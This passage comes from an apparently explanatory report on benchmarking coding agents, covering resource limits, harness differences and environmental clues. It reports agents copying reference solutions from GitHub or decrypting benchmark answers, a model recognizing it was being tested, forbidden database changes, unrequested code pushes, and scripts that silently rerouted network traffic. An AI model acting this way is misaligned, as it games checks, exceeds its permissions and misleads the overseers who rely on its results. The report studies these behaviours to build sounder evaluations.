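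Raising the limit to three times the recommended amount prevented many crashes but added at most about 2 points to the score. According to Anthropic, most runs that crashed under strict enforcement would have failed anyway. Removing the limit cut errors by only another 1.6 points, yet the score rose by almost 4 points. Even if every run saved from crashing at this stage had succeeded, more than 2 points of that gain must have come from runs that had not crashed before. Anthropic attributes the extra gain to agents now being able to use approaches that need a lot of memory, such as installing large packages or running heavy test suites.

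The task `bn-fit-modify` shows how a memory limit can change which skill the benchmark measures. The agent must fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how several variables depend on one another. Some models start by installing the usual Python packages for data science. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics using only Python's standard library, which needs much less memory. A tight limit therefore favors agents that can work with little memory, while a generous one favors agents that make good use of large tools. Both skills are worth testing, but readers need to know the limit to tell which one the score reflects.

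The effect is smaller when tasks need less memory. On 227 SWE-bench tasks, with ten runs each, giving the agent five times the usual memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic found effects in the same direction with other Claude models, though the size of the effect varied. It has not rigorously tested other companies' models.

Anthropic advises readers to be skeptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points until they know the agents ran under matching conditions. This is a sensible rule of thumb for comparing scores that different people obtained on different systems. It is less relevant to an evaluator who tests both agents on the same system, where a smaller gap can be real if there are enough tasks and runs. A gap above 3 points could still be due to hardware, since the most and least generous configurations differed by 6 points.

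### When the clock runs out

Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, tested 13 models from four companies on Terminal-Bench 2.0, with and without its time and memory limits. Each model made five full runs under each condition. They summarize the gain from removing the limits as roughly 5 to 10 points, but for individual models it ranged from 0.7 to 11.9:

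| Model | With limits | Without limits | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 62.7% | 74.6% | 11.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.9% | 83.1% | 9.2 |
| GPT-5.3 | 75.1% | 80.7% | 5.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.6% | 66.3% | 2.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 41.8% | 42.5% | 0.7 |

GPT-5.2 was about a point behind Gemini 3 Flash with the limits and 8 points ahead without them. Each score has a margin of error of about 4 points, so small changes in ranking may be due to chance. But the limits clearly lowered some models' scores more than others', so they affect a comparison even when every agent has the same limits.

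Most of the gain came from a few tasks, such as `train-fasttext`, where agents repeatedly ran out of time under the limits but succeeded reliably without them. Five such tasks out of 89 can change a score by up to 5.6 points.

The time limit also covers time the harness spends waiting for the model's server, repeating failed requests and downloading packages. Gupta and colleagues also found that tasks running at the same time on one machine share its network connection, which slows the downloads. An evaluator who runs more tasks in parallel to finish sooner may therefore lower the score.

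Anthropic has noticed, but not formally measured, that pass rates vary with the time of day, and it suggests spreading runs over several days. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* says the company never reduces a model's quality because of demand or the time of day. A more likely explanation is that replies are slower at busy hours and use up more of the time limit.

An agent may have already written a correct solution when it reaches the time limit. In *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026), 22 of the 81 runs cut off by the time limit had already produced a change that passed the tests. Whether these runs should count as successes depends on how the agent will be used. A developer could keep the code, but an automated system that waits for the agent to finish could not. Reporting timeouts separately lets readers decide how to count them.

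Evaluators also disagree about how to count runs that end in an infrastructure error. Gupta and colleagues count them all as failures. Suppose 60% of all runs succeed and 5.8% end in an infrastructure error. Excluding the runs with errors raises the score to 63.7% (60 / 94.2), which is probably too high if most of them would have failed anyway. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents make applications faster, excludes runs that an outside service interrupted but scores those in which the agent itself used up the memory. This is fairer, because running out of memory can be the agent's own mistake. Evaluators could also repeat each interrupted run from the start, which would keep every task in the score.

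### Calibrating the limits

Anthropic recommends that a benchmark specify both the guaranteed resource allocation and the hard limit for each task. The gap between them should be wide enough to prevent accidental crashes but narrow enough that agents score about the same at either end. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a hard limit of three times the recommended amount met this standard. Other benchmarks may need a different multiple, so evaluators should report the one they use.

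This standard is weak because it treats any difference within the noise as "about the same", and a small calibration test is so noisy that almost any pair of limits would pass. The equivalence test described earlier would be safer.

Terminal-Bench's maintainers have adopted the method. They found eight tasks in version 2.0 whose limits were too tight for at least one valid solution to finish consistently. Justin Bauer, a Terminal-Bench reviewer, reports that testing of version 3.0 again turned up tasks that agents failed only because the limits were too tight for the work involved. For version 4.0, the maintainers ran the tasks with far more time, memory and processing power than they needed, then chose limits that did not affect the results.

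Terminal-Bench now gives every task an eight-hour time limit, which the strongest models rarely or never reach, and reports fewer timeouts and errors than in version 3.0. Most of the remaining errors occur when a model refuses a task or writes a reply longer than the maximum. Claude Sonnet 5 still had trouble with both the time limit and the length of its replies. The maintainers had not switched on a setting that allows longer replies, so some of its failures may be due to the configuration.

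A generous time limit also has a drawback, because an agent that takes seven hours gets the same credit as one that takes ten minutes. Artificial Analysis' *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard* deals with this by listing each agent's average time and cost per task alongside its score.

### The same model in different harnesses

An evaluator who gives every model the same computer and the same time may still be comparing different harnesses. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, an extended version of Terminal-Bench. Each combination of model and harness had one attempt at each task, limited to 15 minutes.

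| Harness | Qwen 3.6 Plus: pass rate | Tokens per solved task | MiniMax M2.5: pass rate | Tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 28,142 | 38% | 36,950 |
| OpenHands-SDK | 50% | 841,201 | 46% | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 1,147,740 | 46% | 1,546,977 |

For each model, pass rates differed by at most 8 points between harnesses, and with only 50 tasks even that gap could be due to chance. The number of tokens per solved task differed about 40-fold. Vats and Golev conclude that the choice of harness affects cost much more than success.

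The 40-fold figure is probably too high. Goose's totals average only about 750 tokens per step with Qwen, although a harness normally resends all the earlier text at every step. In another study, the instructions and tool descriptions alone came to about 800 tokens in a deliberately minimal harness and 16,600 in Claude Code. Goose reports its tokens differently from the other two harnesses, so its totals may leave out most of this repeated text. Vats and Golev calculated the totals for OpenHands-SDK and OpenCode in the same way, and these differed 1.4-fold for one model and 1.8-fold for the other.

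*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) is a stronger test because it also included repeated runs with nothing changed. Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and the minimal harness mini-SWE-agent. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, switching the harness changed the result of 13% of tasks in the median comparison, the same share as rerunning the same harness. Switching the model changed 26%. The harnesses' average scores across the seven models differed by at most 1.5 points.

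Some combinations of model and harness did differ. With the model Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 8 to 9 points below the other two harnesses on 445 easier tasks. One likely cause is that Claude Code prompted the model to continue when a reply reached the maximum length, but OpenCode did not. In OpenCode, 34 runs ended at that limit, and 33 of them failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, however, OpenCode scored 14 points above mini-SWE-agent on the hardest tasks over two runs, while the two harnesses were less than 2 points apart on the easier tasks.

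Cost also depended on the combination of model and harness. For some models, the most expensive harness cost less than 10% more than the cheapest, but for GLM-5.3-Flash it cost three to four times as much. Each task that model solved cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode, with no detectable difference in success. A harness that sends little text at each step isn't always the cheapest. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent took 141 steps, compared with 104 for Claude Code, and used the most tokens of the three harnesses.

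### Whether the score belongs to the model or the whole system

Liu and Han's results partly support using benchmark scores to learn about models. If three well-developed harnesses give nearly the same average, most of a large difference between models probably comes from the models. Arjmandi's tests on 80 private tasks also found small differences between harnesses. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.25 points lower in Anthropic's own harness than in a neutral one, and GPT-5.5 scored 1.25 points higher in OpenAI's. The margins of error were wide, so either harness could still have a real advantage of several points.

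These small differences are hard to reconcile with the gap of almost 22 points that Gorinova and colleagues cite between Claude Opus 4.6's Terminal-Bench scores in two harnesses. One possible explanation is that other settings also differed, since the two scores are separate leaderboard entries. How a harness connects to the benchmark also matters. Liu and Han cite a case where one harness scored 19.1% with a basic connection and 73.4% with a complete one. Their own tests used popular harnesses that they had connected carefully, so their results don't show that every harness is as good.

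The score of a single combination of model and harness is enough for a buyer who will use that combination, but someone making a claim about the model needs to show that the result holds in several harnesses. Someone making a claim about a harness likewise needs to test it with several models, and to repeat the run. In one of Liu and Han's runs, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by a statistically significant 3.4 points, but in the previous run they were within 0.2 points of each other.

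### Software that changes between runs

Harnesses change quickly, and many update themselves. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) counted an average of 18 releases a week for OpenCode and about ten for Qwen Code. At that rate, an evaluation lasting a few days can start with one version and finish with another.

To isolate the effect of updates, Ben Sghaier and colleagues kept one model on their own server and tested it in 35 successive releases of Qwen Code. Each release attempted the same 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks twice. Success rates ranged from 23% to 39%, with no significant trend. Tokens per task rose from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to 668,000 in the latest. One release used 52% more tokens than the release a day earlier, with the same success rate. The developers' automated tests did not detect the increase.

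Some of the ups and downs in success across releases probably reflect real changes in the harness, but fewer than the raw figures suggest. Ben Sghaier and colleagues attribute the ups and downs to such changes because the two runs of each release agreed closely, but the runs gave different results on 12.3% of tasks. By the earlier method for estimating noise from two runs, each release's average has a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. Among 35 equally good releases, the best and worst would then typically differ by about 10 points through chance alone, compared with the observed range of 16 points.

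A company's own evaluations can also miss the effects of an update. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, three changes in March and April 2026 made Claude Code worse for some users:

| Change | In effect | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| A lower default for how long the model reasons | March 4 to April 7 | Users found the agent less intelligent |
| Deleting old reasoning from sessions idle for over an hour | March 26 to April 10 | A bug kept deleting reasoning at every later step, so the agent became forgetful |
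| An instruction to write shorter messages | April 16 to April 20 | Scores fell by 3% on one evaluation |

Anthropic's evaluations did not reproduce the problems at first. Anthropic had tested the instruction to write shorter messages for several weeks without seeing a decline, and found the 3% drop only when it ran a broader set of evaluations. Most evaluations could not have caught the bug, because they start each task in a fresh session and don't leave the session idle for an hour. None of the changes affected the model itself, so anyone testing the same model through another harness would not have seen the problems.

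The service that supplies the model can also change. In August and early September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's infrastructure intermittently made Claude's responses worse, and the company at first had trouble distinguishing the complaints from ordinary variation.

Dependencies, the packages a program relies on, can also change the score. A lockfile lists the exact version of each one, so every installation gives the same result. Microsoft's *The hidden variables in your agent eval* (2026) points out that an evaluation without a lockfile tests something different, because the agent has to choose the packages itself. Both tests are useful, but a team that adds a lockfile between two evaluations has changed the task.

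Starting every run with the same installed software is not always enough. Outside changes broke some Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks even though they came in ready-made containers. Liu and Han blocked all network access except to the model, which also stopped agents from looking up the answers. In an early test with internet access, 71% of the DeepSeek and Qwen runs had downloaded the human fix from GitHub. But OpenCode normally downloads its search program the first time it needs it, so Liu and Han had to install that program in advance to avoid testing OpenCode without a working search tool.

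Microsoft also warns that a test container may not have a language server, the program that usually checks developers' code for errors as they write it. Without one, an agent may build on a mistake it could have corrected at once, and find it only when the program fails to compile.

### The record to keep with every result

Microsoft recommends storing a list of the operating system, tools, model, harness and language-server settings with each result. The cases above suggest a few additions. Here is an invented example of a complete record:

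| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, provider, high reasoning effort, replies of up to 64,000 tokens |
| Harness | Claude Code 2.1.263, automatic updates off |
| Hardware | Processor model, 4 cores, 4 GB of memory guaranteed, container killed at 12 GB |
| Time | Two-hour limit, eight tasks in parallel, run on December 1–3 |
| Software | Operating system and container version, lockfile supplied, language server version |
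| Network | Model's server only |
| Interrupted runs | Three restarted after service failures, two timeouts counted as failures |

If a score changes unexpectedly, the team can compare the new record with the old one, then restore the differing items one at a time, rerunning the tasks after each change. A hosted model can't be restored this way if its provider has changed or withdrawn it. For such cases, a team can keep an open-weight model on its own server, with a fixed version of a harness, and run it in every evaluation. If that model's score and the commercial agent's score both fall, the cause is probably in the tasks, the graders or the test environment. If only the commercial agent's score falls, the team should look first at that agent's model, harness or connection.

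## How names, files and other clues in the environment steer the agent

An agent can write different programs on two test machines with identical memory, time limits and software versions because it reads different text on each. For example, an evaluator may name a folder without much thought, but the model receives the name along with the prompt and may treat it as information about the task.

A clue here is anything in the agent's environment that changes its work without being part of the request. A folder called `test-workspace` is a clue that probably exists only because someone is running an evaluation. The operating system is also a clue, but agents see it when developers use them too, so removing it would make the evaluation less realistic.

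### How incidental text reaches the model

According to Microsoft's *How AI coding agents actually use your technology* (2026), the harness usually sends the model the name of the operating system, the full path of the working folder and some of the project's files, along with the prompt, the standing instructions and the list of tools. The evaluator writes the prompt and chooses the files, but the path depends on where the evaluation software creates the folder. Microsoft points out that nobody reviews the path as part of the task.

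The agent receives more text as it works. If a build fails, the error message may contain the full path of the faulty file, which repeats the account name and folder names. Tools can return whole pages of documentation. Microsoft has seen text from extensions cause agents to upgrade a project to a framework version the developer had not asked for, or to switch programming languages partway through a task.

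Text that an agent finds can even override the prompt. In a test that Microsoft (2026) published in July, the prompt asked for an upgrade of a SharePoint Framework project from version 1.21.1 to 1.22.0. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose 1.22.1, the version in Microsoft's online documentation, in all five runs, while Claude Sonnet 5 followed the request every time (p = 0.008, Fisher's exact test). Microsoft did not compare runs with and without the documentation, but Sonnet 4.6's wrong version number fairly clearly came from there.

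Hiding the path from the agent creates other problems. Schmid (2026) removed the line in the model's instructions that names the working folder. This fixed one fault, in which the agent changed folders in the command line and then gave its file-writing tool a path that no longer made sense. But results on every other evaluation got worse because the agent had no information about where it was working. It's therefore better to give the folder a harmless name than to hide its path.

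### The `azureuser` account and the `poc` folder

Microsoft wanted to know whether agents would choose Azure, its own cloud service, when a prompt didn't name a cloud service. The evaluation ran under an account named `azureuser`, so the word "azure" appeared in every file path and error message the agent saw. The agent picked Azure, but Microsoft had no runs under another account name, so it could not tell whether the agent would have picked Azure anyway.

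This is an observation, not a controlled comparison. A controlled version would run the same prompts under several account names and change nothing else. Here are invented results:

| Account name | Runs in which the agent chose Azure |
|---|---|
| `azureuser` | 85% |
| `dev` | 45% |
| `awsuser` | 25% |

With these results, the best estimate of the agent's default preference would be 45%, and the name `azureuser` would account for another 40 points. The third row helps show that the agent responds to the cloud service's name and not just to any unusual account name.

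A clue like this can distort a comparison of runs with and without an extension, even when it is present in both. Suppose the extension raises the share of runs that choose Azure from 45% to 80% under the neutral name, a gain of 35 points. Under `azureuser` the share starts at 85%, so the extension can add at most 15 points, and a company may decide it isn't worth shipping.

Microsoft also reports that folder names such as `poc` (for "proof of concept"), `test` and `demo` make agents treat the work as disposable. In its evaluations, agents in such folders skipped authentication, simplified error handling and wrote fixed values into the code instead of using configuration files. The explanation is plausible, but Microsoft reports no runs of the same tasks in a neutrally named folder. An agent asked only to "build a REST API" (an interface that other programs call over the web) might leave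 out authentication in any folder. If the folder name does matter, a company that mistakes its effect for the agent's normal behavior could spend weeks writing instructions to fix a problem its customers don't have.

Microsoft expects a specific prompt, such as one asking for a production-ready API with full authentication, to usually outweigh the folder name. The Sonnet 4.6 runs are a reason not to rely on this with every model, although a page of documentation probably influences an agent much more than one word in a path does. The prompt's subject can also be a clue. Microsoft notes that agents assume different standards of quality when asked for a to-do app than when asked for a sales billing system.

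### The same request on Windows and Linux

Microsoft has better evidence on operating systems because it ran the same prompts on Windows and Linux with four models. Several models chose Python or Node.js on Linux but .NET, Microsoft's application platform, on Windows. One switched completely from Python on Linux to .NET on Windows, and its application code and deployment method also differed.

This comparison shows that the operating system matters, but not which part of it. The model sees the word "Windows" in its instructions, but it also gets Windows file paths, different installed programs and a different shell (the program that carries out typed commands). An evaluator could partly separate these by recording which language the model chooses before it runs any command. Any difference at that point must come from the text the harness supplied at the start.

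The shell may also affect how well the agent works after it has chosen a language. Agents usually use PowerShell on Windows and bash or a close relative on Linux and macOS. Microsoft says that models have seen far more bash in training, write it more fluently and recover from errors in it more reliably. It gives no figures, but in a later July article, Microsoft (2026) lists "PowerShell is just a different shell syntax" among several reasonable assumptions that its tests contradicted. Another was that an agent will run a script it is given. In ten runs, the agent never ran the script and instead worked through the steps one at a time.

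Testing on one system can therefore hide a problem with the product. Suppose agents succeed with a company's SDK 85% of the time on Linux, where they mostly write Python, and 60% of the time on Windows, where they mostly write .NET. If 70% of the company's customers use Windows and the rest use Linux, the success rate across all customers is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 85% = 67.5%. A team that tests only on Linux would report 85% and might never look at its .NET documentation.

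Naming the language in the prompt would remove most of the difference in what agents choose. That would make the task more representative if customers usually name one. If they don't, it would make the task less representative, because the operating system's influence on the choice is part of what the company needs to measure.

### Version labels

Programmers often number releases by a convention called semantic versioning. A change in the first number, as from 1.4.2 to 2.0.0, means the release may break programs that use the old one. If only the last number changes, as from 1.4.2 to 1.4.3, the release should contain only small repairs.

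Mastykarz (2026) tested how much agents rely on version numbers by giving them the same breaking upgrade under two labels. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked the upgrade in all ten runs when it was labeled 2.0.0, but in only two of ten when it was labeled 1.4.3, where it often left the application broken. The label is the obvious explanation for the difference (Fisher's test, p ≈ 0.0007). Across the full experiment of nearly 1,000 runs, agents differed in whether they paid attention to version numbers, so Sonnet 5.5's behavior may not be typical.

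Version labels, unlike test account names, are meant to influence the reader. An agent that checks 2.0.0 more carefully than 1.4.3 is following the convention, as a hurried programmer would. But an evaluator who carelessly labels a breaking practice release 1.0.1 creates an unusually deceptive task. To predict everyday performance, the evaluator should use labels in the proportions developers encounter. If 5% of breaking releases had a misleading label, an agent with Sonnet 5.5's rates would check 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 20 = 96% of them. Mislabeled upgrades are still worth testing separately, because they show what the agent does when nothing warns it.

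### Stand-ins for outside services

Many tasks involve a service outside the workspace, such as a payment system or GitHub. Microsoft notes that if an agent calls the real service during an evaluation, every run either costs money or changes live data. So evaluators often build a stand-in, a program that accepts the same requests and returns realistic replies. The agent may behave differently if it can tell that the service is a stand-in, or if the stand-in lacks something the agent normally responds to.

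In October 2026, Mastykarz reported replacing GitHub with a local git remote, which stores the shared copy of the code without an online service. This made no difference when the prompt asked the agent to push its work (send it to the shared copy) or rebase it (reapply it on top of newer changes). But the rate at which the agent pushed without being asked fell by 11 percentage points.

The local copy is therefore a good substitute for testing whether an agent can carry out git operations on request. But it makes the agent look more restrained than it would be on GitHub, so it is poorly suited to testing whether the agent publishes code without permission. This is a problem because the risk of unrequested actions is a major reason to want a stand-in. A disposable GitHub repository with nothing valuable in it would be a closer match.

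A team needs many runs to check its own substitute for such effects. If an agent pushes without being asked in 30% of runs with the real service and 19% with the substitute, the team needs about 236 runs of each, by the usual sample-size formula, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With five runs of each, it would almost certainly miss the difference.

### Answers and grading rules within the agent's reach

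Some clues give the agent part or all of the answer. Microsoft has seen teams put the grading rules in the same prompt as the task. The agent then adjusts its work to the rules, so the evaluation measures how well it follows them.

Such a leak can also hide the value of a company's instructions. Suppose the instructions raise the success rate from 40% to 70% by giving agents the current names of the SDK's functions. If agents can also read those names in the grading rules, the success rate might be 80% without the instructions and 85% with them. The measured gain falls from 30 points to 5 because agents without the instructions can get the names from the grading rules.

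An evaluator can follow the earlier advice to state any requirement that the tests enforce, and still keep grading rules out of the prompt, by asking what a developer would have written if nobody were grading. A developer who needs a particular file format would mention it, but would not list the ways a grader will check for correct use of the SDK.

Files left over from earlier runs can make an unreliable agent pass consistently. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving a task, but every solution stays in the workspace and the agent copies it in later runs. The chance of success rises from 50% on the first run to 75% on the second and 97% on the fifth, and the average over five runs is 81%. Leftover files can also distort comparisons, as when an instruction file from one condition remains in place during the baseline runs. Starting each run from a fresh copy of the workspace prevents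 both problems, provided that anything the agent stored elsewhere is also reset.

The workspace may also contain the reference solution, the fix a human wrote, even when blocking internet access stops the agent from downloading it. Benchmarks built from real projects usually include the project's version history, and a careless copy of that history may include changes made after the task's starting point.

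Superconductor's *preventing agent cheating* describes 49 contaminated attempts at the company's own coding benchmark, in which agents found the reference solution. Twelve involved searching GitHub, ten of them by agents using the model Grok 4.5. A leak that some agents exploit more than others can change the ranking as well as raise the scores. The tests can't detect this because a copied solution passes them, but it was visible in the agents' work logs.

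Superconductor now cleans the workspace before each run by removing links to outside copies and any material from after the task's starting point. It keeps the history up to that point. This is better than deleting the whole history, because developers' projects have one and an agent can learn from it why the code looks as it does.

### When a model recognizes the test

An agent that realizes it is being evaluated may look for the answers or behave more carefully than usual. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model identified the benchmark and decrypted its answers. Encrypting a benchmark's answers is therefore not enough to protect them from a capable model. BrowseComp asks models to find obscure information on the web, so these cases don't show how often coding agents behave this way.

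Folder names could help a coding agent recognize that it is being tested. Evaluation software needs a new folder for each run, and Mastykarz notes that the easiest way to get one is to create a temporary folder with a random name. If the path also contains the word "eval", that word appears at every step, in both the agent's instructions and its tool output. Changing the name takes almost no effort, so a team can do it without first measuring whether the word matters.

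Even when a folder has a neutral name, the model may recognize that the task is a test. It may know a well-known Django issue from its training data, or notice that a project supposedly in daily use has no recent changes. Comparing runs in folders with and without "eval" in their names therefore measures the effect of the word, not of recognizing a test. If the two sets of runs look the same, the model may have taken both for real work or recognized both as tests, or recognizing a test may not have changed its behavior.

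A remark in a transcript such as "this looks like a benchmark" is evidence that the model recognized a test, but the absence of such remarks isn't evidence that it suspected nothing. Pass rates may also be the wrong thing to compare, because an agent that suspects a test might solve the same number of tasks while asking permission more often or deleting fewer files. An evaluator interested in those habits has to count those actions directly.

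### Matching users' machines without the accidental clues

Microsoft treats a clean environment and a representative one as separate requirements. To meet both, it proposes using the operating system and harness that most customers have, then giving the account and folders neutral names. It advises matching the operating system and harness first because it considers them the largest sources of variation in its own results. Teams often test command-line agents in Linux containers instead, which are easier to automate, even if their customers use an editor on Windows.

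The proposal works well for clues that only the evaluation introduced, such as a folder named after the product under test. The meaning of "neutral" is less clear for clues that real machines also contain. Microsoft suggests the path `/workspace/project`, but few developers keep their work there, and some do work in folders called `poc` or `demo`. If customers often build prototypes in such folders and agents leave out authentication there, those customers have a real problem that a clean environment would hide.

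The choice of name should depend on the question. To learn which cloud service an agent prefers by default, the evaluator should remove every mention of a cloud service. To predict what customers will get, the evaluator should sample realistic paths and use them equally in both conditions of any comparison. Even two or three paths would show whether the result depends on the name.

Live error checking by a language server is harder to classify. Microsoft has observed agents correcting the reported errors before finishing a turn, so the developer never sees the errors and the agent seems to have been right the first time. The feedback strongly hints at the correct answer, which is a reason to remove it from a clean test, but removing it would make the test less representative because most developers' machines provide it.

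A test without this feedback can still compare agents on equal terms. GitLab's *Preliminary Eval Results for GKG against SWE-Bench Lite* describes a test of GitLab's knowledge-graph tool for code in which neither the reference agent nor the agent with the tool had a shell or a language server. GitLab acknowledges that both agents lacked help an editor usually provides. The tool might add less for developers whose agents already get some of the same information from a language server.

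An invented example shows how large this effect could be for a company testing its instructions for agents:

| | Without instructions | With instructions | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No language server | 50% | 75% | 25 points |
| Language server | 70% | 78% | 8 points |

Here the instructions and the language server correct many of the same mistakes, so only developers without a language server get the full 25-point gain. If 80% of customers have a language server, the average gain is 11.4 points.

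It therefore makes sense to keep the language server whenever customers have one. Its messages respond to the agent's own code, and the agent would get similar ones in real use, whereas the name `azureuser` was there only because of how Microsoft had set up the machine. But Microsoft notes that newer versions of a language server may give more precise messages, that a project's strictness settings decide which errors appear, and that extensions such as ESLint add warnings. The evaluator should copy these settings from a typical customer's project, since the strictest configuration could lead the agent to fix mistakes that most customers' agents would leave in.

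## From a score to a fix

Even with realistic tasks, repaired graders, enough runs and test machines that match its customers', a company may still not know what to do about its score. If agents succeed with its SDK 65% of the time, it could rewrite the documentation, change the SDK or leave both alone.

A result is actionable if it would change what the team does next and also points to a cause. Many results meet only half of this definition. A fall from 90% to 60% may be reason to delay a release, but the team can't fix the problem until it finds out what went wrong. A team may also know exactly why agents fail with a feature but have no reason to act because it plans to remove the feature next month.

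Finding no effect can be actionable too. Mastykarz tested three styles of API with six models in 1,356 runs, and the style did not determine whether agents succeeded. A company about to redesign its API to help agents could drop the plan and look for the problem elsewhere.

Before paying for any runs, a team can write down what it would do after a high score and after a low one. If the two plans are the same, the evaluation isn't worth running. The team also shouldn't run an evaluation more often than it can respond to the results. Microsoft points out that daily runs are pointless if nobody can investigate a drop until the following week.

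### A baseline, and a result for each check

Suppose agents pass 65% of their runs with a company's new instructions. If they pass 40% in the baseline condition, without the instructions, the instructions probably help. If they also pass 65% at baseline, the instructions give every customer's agent extra text to process without raising the pass rate. If they pass 80% at baseline, the instructions do harm.

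The right baseline depends on the question. Comparing scores with and without the instructions shows whether they are worth having at all, while comparing the current version with last month's shows whether the latest edit improved them. The two comparisons can give different answers, because instructions that beat the bare model by 30 points may have beaten it by 40 before the edit.

The team behind Azure Cosmos DB, a Microsoft database service, made both kinds of comparison. Anglin (2026), in *Scope*, reports that the team first compared bare models with models using its Agent Kit, a package of guidance for agents, on eight tasks in five programming languages. Based on the findings, the team resolved 20 issues in the kit and 27 in the documentation. It then measured the effect of one update to the kit. The share of results that used hierarchical partition keys, which divide data among servers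 by several fields instead of one, rose from 47% to 100%. The share that used OFFSET/LIMIT, a way of fetching results page by page that uses more computing resources on later pages, fell from 47% to 0%.

Both figures are more useful than a total score because each corresponds to a piece of advice that the team can rewrite. They don't show that the finished applications ran faster or cost less, though. The team was testing whether agents followed its advice, which improves the applications only if the advice is good.

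Reporting each check separately can also reveal effects that cancel out in the total. In an invented example, a company checks whether each of 20 applications compiles and whether it renews its login tokens. New instructions raise the number that renew tokens from 8 to 16 but lower the number that compile from 18 to 10. The total is 26 out of 40 checks either way, so someone who saw only the total would think the instructions did nothing, when they contain one passage worth keeping and another that breaks the build.

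### Reading the transcripts

A failed check shows which requirement a run missed, but rarely why. A run that passes every check can still contain something the team would want to fix. In November 2026, Mastykarz described a task on which all five runs produced a working script and nothing in the score looked wrong. The transcripts showed that in every run the agent had read a DLL (a file of compiled code) as raw bytes to find the names of some plugins. Three of the five scripts would also have quietly rerouted the network traffic of a CI runner, a machine that builds and tests a team's code automatically.

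The agents got the names they needed by reading the DLL, which suggests they had no easier way to find them. A published list of the names, or a command that prints them, might save later agents that work. The rerouted traffic is a defect in the finished script, so passing the script was a false acceptance. The team could catch this defect by comparing the network settings before and after the script runs. Five runs are too few to show how common either workaround is, but they are enough to justify both fixes.

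An LLM judge can miss serious failures when it does this reading. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, tested one on simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. In 11 conversations, the agent made a change to the database that the rules forbade. The judge passed at least 10 of them, even though it had the rules and the transcript. It was also consistent, repeating its verdicts 98.2% of the time. A stronger judge passed 6 of the 11, while a simple program that compared the expected changes with the recorded ones caught them all. So Jarmak's advice to leave such checks to ordinary code applies here too, once a person knows which action to look for.

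Evaluators need to read failed runs to find out whether the agent or the evaluation was at fault. Anthropic says that when a leading model fails a task in every one of many attempts, the task is usually broken. Its Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. A researcher then found that the grader rejected 96.12 because the reference answer was 96.124991…, that some instructions were ambiguous, and that randomness made some results impossible to reproduce exactly. After these faults were fixed and Anthropic moved the model to a less restrictive harness, it scored 95%. Because the harness also changed, the faults in the evaluation don't account for the whole 53-point gain.

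Unexpectedly good results deserve the same suspicion. When Claude Fable 5 scored 72.9% on CursorBench, Cursor's staff wondered whether it was cheating and read its transcripts on the hardest tasks. Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* reports that they found real solutions. Anthropic has an obvious interest in reporting this about its own model, but reading the transcripts is a good check for any team.

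A large evaluation produces more transcripts than a team can read. Khan (2026), in *Evals Are Broken, Use Them Anyway*, suggests having another agent read the failed runs and group them by cause, such as skipped tests or a broken file-reading tool. The team can then start with the cause that affects the most tasks. It seems sensible to adjust the order of repairs for how often customers meet each problem, which may differ from how often it occurs in the evaluation. Given Im's results, it also seems sensible for someone to read a sample of the transcripts to check the grouping.

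Even a convincing transcript only suggests a cause. Microsoft's *How to test agent experience changes without shipping them* (2026) therefore treats every proposed fix as a hypothesis, such as that a warning in the release notes will make agents use the command-line tool instead of attempting an upgrade by hand. The only way to know whether the warning works is to run the task with and without it, because Microsoft has repeatedly seen changes that seemed obvious produce unexpected results. Mastykarz found, for instance, that when two pages of documentation disagree, agents often notice the conflict and follow the wrong page anyway.

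### Four tasks, four decisions

Here is an invented evaluation of new instructions for a login SDK. It has four tasks, each run five times per condition.

| Task | With the instructions | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Add a login page | 5/5 | 1/5 |
| Upgrade from the old SDK | 3/5 | 2/5 |
| Install the SDK | 5/5 | 5/5 |
| Add a way to sign out | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| Total | 13/20 (65%) | 8/20 (40%) |

A manager who saw only the totals would probably ship the instructions and move on. The individual tasks call for four different decisions.

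The login page results are a reason to keep the instructions. Agents succeeded five times with the instructions and once without them. That difference is only just significant by an exact test, but the transcripts make chance a less likely explanation. Agents without the instructions called a function that the SDK no longer contains, while agents with them called its replacement.

The company needs more runs to tell whether the upgrade helps. Three successes against two is compatible with a large benefit, no benefit or some harm. The company might commit to 20 new runs in each condition if many customers are about to upgrade, but it can accept not knowing the effect if few are.

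Agents can install the SDK without help, so this task can't show any benefit from the instructions. The company can drop it from the comparison or keep it as a regression check, a task that agents should nearly always pass and that the company reruns to catch new faults. The company can also try deleting the installation passage, since agents evidently don't need it.

The company has to inspect the task to interpret the sign-out results. It reads all ten transcripts and finds that several agents with the instructions built a working sign-out button. Their code failed because the test calls a function named `end_session`, a name that wasn't in the prompt. Another team's program will call this function, so a real developer would have given the agent its name. The company adds the name to the prompt and reruns the task in both conditions. The agent now succeeds in 4 of 5 runs with the instructions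 and still in none without them.

The totals become 17 out of 20 (85%) and 8 out of 20 (40%). The improvement is 45 percentage points instead of 25, so the faulty task had hidden almost half of it. The company should still read some successful runs on the other tasks, in case its tests pass broken work.

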